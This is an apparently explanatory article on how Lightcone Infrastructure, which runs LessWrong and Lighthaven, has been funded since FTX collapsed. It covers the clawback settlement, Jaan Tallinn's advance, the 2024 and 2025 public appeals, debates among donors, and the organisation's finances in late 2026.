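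A commenter asked why Lightcone had not given the money back, especially as Habryka had often criticised the effective altruism movement over FTX. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, had repaid everything it received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had already spent or promised nearly all of its grants when the fraud came to light. After paying the builders, it had run out of money by early 2023, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. That year he asked his two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts and did not say whether any of it was for a settlement.

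Habryka and another commenter also disagreed about whether the law is fair to charities. A 1998 act protects some donations by individuals from claims like this one, and Habryka thought Congress should have included gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter pointed out that the act doesn't protect donations made with intent to defraud creditors, so a wider version would not have helped Lightcone. The commenter also thought a charity had at least got some good out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing.

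### The settlement and Tallinn's advance

Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate turned this down without a counter-offer. By November 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka describes this as around half of what FTX had given and puts legal fees at another 15%. FTX's grants totaled $3.9 million, so the settlement was about 44% of that and the fees were close to $600,000. Together they cost roughly $2.3 million, about a year of Lightcone's ordinary spending before 2023.

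The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. He put off plans for a research institute to replace Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, because an organisation facing a lawsuit from FTX was badly placed to host one.

Lightcone could not have paid $1.7 million itself. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the money and treated most of it as an advance on later donations. Whenever SFF recommends a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn pays half and keeps the other half, until he has kept $1.29 million. SFF therefore has to recommend $2.58 million before Lightcone receives its grants in full again. Tallinn chose $1.29 million instead of the full $1.7 million because he thought it fairer, so the remaining $410,000 was in effect a gift.

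Habryka estimated that Lightcone was left with about a sixth of the support it had received from three large funders in 2022. Two of them had gone, and half of the third's money would now pay for work that Lightcone had already done with FTX's grants. He called the calculation extremely rough, and it applies only until Lightcone clears the advance. In December 2025 he expected Lightcone to be very close to clearing it if that winter's fundraiser reached its target.

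## Who has paid for Lightcone since?

Lightcone has since relied mostly on individual donors. In 2023, after FTX had collapsed, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave it $1 million. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire $50,000, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. At the end of the year, Habryka gave about $300,000 from his own cryptocurrency, which had gone up in value. These five gifts total about $2.45 million, not far short of the $2.96 million that Open Philanthropy awarded that October to cover two years.

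Over the same period, Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million. The $8 million presumably includes building work at Lighthaven, since Lightcone's other spending had averaged $2.3 million.

Lightcone also cut pay. Its policy was to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry. For six to eight months of 2024 it paid them half that on average, and Habryka took no salary. He didn't think this could last, and expected to lose staff if it continued.

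### The first public appeal

In November 2024, Lightcone had little money left and asked the public for $3 million. The first million would cover the overdue interest on Lighthaven and keep Lightcone going until May 2025. The second would last until the next interest payment in November, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

The appeal raised just over $2 million from about 600 people before it closed in January 2025. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects in effective altruism, made up the difference in mid-2025.

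In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure thanked both funds but didn't say how much they gave. Donations over the year almost exactly matched Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million, and the public appeal had brought in just over $2 million. If the two figures cover the same period, the funds' grants and any other gifts totaled about $1 million.

The grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund was unexpected. A year earlier, Habryka had written that Lightcone had never applied to it, because he spent 10% to 20% of his time as a manager of its sister fund, the Long Term Future Fund, and the two funds shared a senior manager. He worried that if this colleague turned Lightcone down, it might look as though he could retaliate by recommending less for projects the colleague liked. A commenter thought this conflict of interest was modest by the standards of effective altruism. Habryka doesn't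 expect a second grant, because the Infrastructure Fund is becoming part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and he thinks the fund's new leaders will worry more about their reputation.

### Why SFF could not fill the gap

SFF was the only one of the three big funders left. Its recommenders have to stay out of decisions about their friends. Lightcone's staff are friends with many of the people SFF tends to recruit, so historically about half the recommenders could not recommend money for Lightcone. Tallinn was also keeping half of each award to recover his advance on the FTX settlement.

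Habryka's estimate that one sixth of the 2022 funding remained counts half of SFF's share and treats the three funders as equally large. In fact, Open Philanthropy had awarded $5.3 million and FTX had given $3.9 million by the end of 2022, while SFF had given about $2.3 million by that July. On those figures, SFF gave a fifth of the money, so a tenth remained. Any SFF awards in the second half of 2022 would raise that share. Neither estimate counts individual donors, who gave more than $2 million in 2023.

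LessWrong can't make up the difference by selling advertising. Habryka estimated that its 20 million page views a year would earn about $2 per thousand, or $40,000 in all. The site costs more than $1 million a year.

### The December 2025 appeal

Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025, a third of it for the previous year's interest.

| Use of donations in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's shortfall for the year | $0.4 million |
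| Interest on Lighthaven deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| LessWrong and all other projects | $1.7 million |
| **Total** | **$3.1 million** |

Some of the other projects brought in money, but not much. Lightcone received about $100,000 for building the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, which was less than it paid its staff for the work. LessOnline, its yearly festival for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, a month-long residency in which 41 writers each published a post a day, lost about $50,000, mostly in rent that Lightcone could have earned by letting someone else use the campus.

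With the overdue interest paid, Habryka expected to need about $2 million to carry on as before in 2026, including one more major project and one or two new hires. He set the target at $3 million. Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank.

If the appeal raised only $1.4 million, he said, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the building next to Lighthaven, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost campus income. With less than that, and no firm promises of more, he expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven. He would find a home for LessWrong's content but did not want to run the site on a much smaller budget.

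SFF agreed to match donations up to $2.6 million. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, which would have been worth up to $650,000. Because Tallinn was still keeping half of the match, Lightcone would get 12.5%, or up to $325,000, and the other half would count towards the advance. A gift of $1,000 therefore brought Lightcone $125 in extra cash and reduced what it owed Tallinn by the same amount.

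Scott Alexander promoted the appeal in *Open Thread 413* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lightcone Infrastructure's main donation page showed $1,457,155 by June 2026 and only $1,200 more in August, so the appeal was effectively over. The page listed 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000 each.

That total leaves out gifts made in other ways. Habryka's Manifund profile lists four gifts to Lightcone worth $145,000 around the turn of the year and another $1,100 in the spring. These bring the total to about $1.6 million, and SFF's match on that sum would add $200,000. Donors could also send shares, cryptocurrency or bank transfers directly. Lightcone almost certainly raised more than the $1.4 million it needed to survive, and it probably came close to $2 million. It would have reached $3 million only if more than $1 million came by other routes.

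### Should people donate?

Both appeals drew long arguments in the comments, many of them from people who had already given. Donors commonly gave to pay Lightcone back for something they had used for years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 in 2024. He chose an amount that would keep LessWrong reasonably well funded if all its users followed the same rule. He thought that money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid serious cuts would probably do more good elsewhere.

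The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the strongest endorsement, calling Lightcone his top choice in any category. He disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent, and had known its staff for a long time.

Another evaluator, whom Habryka quotes in the 2025 appeal, thought Lightcone was a good choice but not the best one, and used made-up numbers to explain why. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better. Lightcone is then worth two points, twice as much as an average safety group. But if well-directed policy work is worth five points, a donor who can identify such work should fund it instead.

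LessWrong costs $1.4 million a year, and most of that pays for people. Habryka put the labour of the four or so who worked on it at about $800,000. One critic wrote that a website of this size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the total, which is about right for the servers alone, at around $120,000.

He argued that the site needs them because the original LessWrong had moderators and working servers and still declined. Nobody was developing it, and it missed the move to mobile phones. He expected the current site to die within three or four years if development slowed sharply. Moderation has also become harder, because new content more than tripled in 2025 and much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules.

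The history of the old site is a good reason to keep some developers, but it doesn't show how many the site needs. Rose's guess that returns diminish steeply at LessWrong matters most, because donors were being asked to pay for the last few staff, not the first. Rose was also sceptical about some of the projects on Habryka's wish list for 2025.

One user worried that new features were cluttering the site and might make it worse. Habryka replied with pictures of the same page a year apart, the newer one visibly simpler, and the user became more optimistic about paying for development.

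Lightcone's 2025 budget allowed $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each. A pseudonymous commenter asked whether Lightcone had considered halving its salaries. Habryka replied that he had already done it that year. He said the budget figure included office space, food, insurance and payroll taxes, and that actual salaries were about a fifth lower. The commenter thanked him and planned to donate.

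Several people wanted to support only part of Lightcone but disagreed about which part. Some valued LessWrong and feared their money would go to the Lighthaven campus. Another commenter wanted to fund only Lighthaven, and thought LessWrong encouraged groupthink and had drained discussion from independent blogs.

Someone with close ties to the team checked the claim about blogs by counting comments on Mowshowitz's blog. His posts there drew 284 comments in the first three months of 2017, before the new LessWrong opened. A series he published over two months in 2020 drew 259, and including the comments on LessWrong more than doubled that total. This is evidence against the claim, but it covers one popular writer, and the two sets of posts were on different subjects.

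Habryka turned down the idea of separate donations for LessWrong because they would change nothing unless they were larger than the site's whole budget. If Lightcone already plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong, a $200,000 gift reserved for the site just frees $200,000 of other money for something else. He invited donors to tell him what they would like more of, but would not promise to stay out of new projects.

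Those projects lost him at least one large donor. Someone who had given $100,000 in 2024 decided not to give in 2025, though he still thought LessWrong deserved money. He was unenthusiastic about campaigns to influence the public and about *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. Lightcone had built the report's website, and *Deciding to Win* had asked Habryka to add a note that hiring Lightcone did not mean endorsing it. The donor thought it was risky to work so hard for people who did not want to mention Lightcone's name. He would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the rest did research or built something new. A staff member replied that often only one or two of the core team were focusing on LessWrong.

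Mikhail Samin argued against giving to Lightcone at all. He said that LessWrong's value comes mainly from its writers, that Lightcone spends far more than the site needs, and that Habryka "puts personal conflicts above shared goals". Habryka included this summary of Samin's case among the endorsements in his own appeal.

Samin's most specific complaint was about Lighthaven. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken there at a conference run by an outside group, and Samin thought donors should not subsidise a venue that might help AI companies build dangerous systems. He quoted Habryka, who said in 2024 that he would rent to such companies for a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax".

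Habryka wrote in exasperation that he had already corrected Samin several times. He said Lighthaven looks for clients whose work it values and charges others more, sometimes enormously more. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably get a discount, Anthropic's alignment team would pay a small surcharge, and an OpenAI team working on more powerful models would pay a much larger one. But he would not ban groups for inviting people he disagreed with, because he wanted both the forum and the campus to be places for open argument.

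He insisted that this had always been his policy. That may be true, but a donor who read "somewhat more" in 2024 could not have known that the surcharge might be enormous. Even people who don't mind Altman speaking there could reasonably want the clear public policy Samin requested.

### The position in late 2026

Without MATS, Lighthaven began 2026 with much of its summer unbooked. Habryka asked supporters to bring events as well as donations. He wrote that for many weeks of the year, a $100,000 booking would be worth as much to him as a $70,000 donation, because the space would otherwise go unused.

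He hoped for more help from the staff of AI companies. In December 2025 he put the chance of Anthropic going public in 2026 at 35%. With the company's matching programme, he thought its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, though he expected only about half of that to actually be given. Anthropic was still preparing to go public in November 2026, when it filed an amended S-1, the registration document for a public share sale.

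Habryka doesn't want Lightcone to depend on money from people at the leading AI companies. He would accept at most 40% to 50% of its funding from them, not counting DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considers more independent. On a budget of $2 million, a 40% limit would be $800,000. A commenter argued that twenty or more employees with different opinions would be a safer source than Open Philanthropy had been. Habryka agreed, but he already regretted relying so heavily on Open Philanthropy. He thought colleagues tend to share beliefs and might all stop giving if Lightcone criticised their employers. Even with a limit, he expected Lightcone to benefit indirectly, because the new money would free other donors to support it.

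Lightcone has also started helping other people give money away. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a platform where evaluators vet applications and donors who like the same project split the cost, without committing anything in advance. The first round of grants has already been decided. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) made the platform a focus of his giving advice on 1 December.

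The platform may do little for Lightcone's own budget. When Habryka ran Lightspeed Grants, he did not feel comfortable applying to it, and he complained that building such systems left Lightcone with fewer places to ask for funding. Lightcone does not appear to have opened a new public appeal by the start of December, but one donor gave it $15,000 through Manifund in mid-November.
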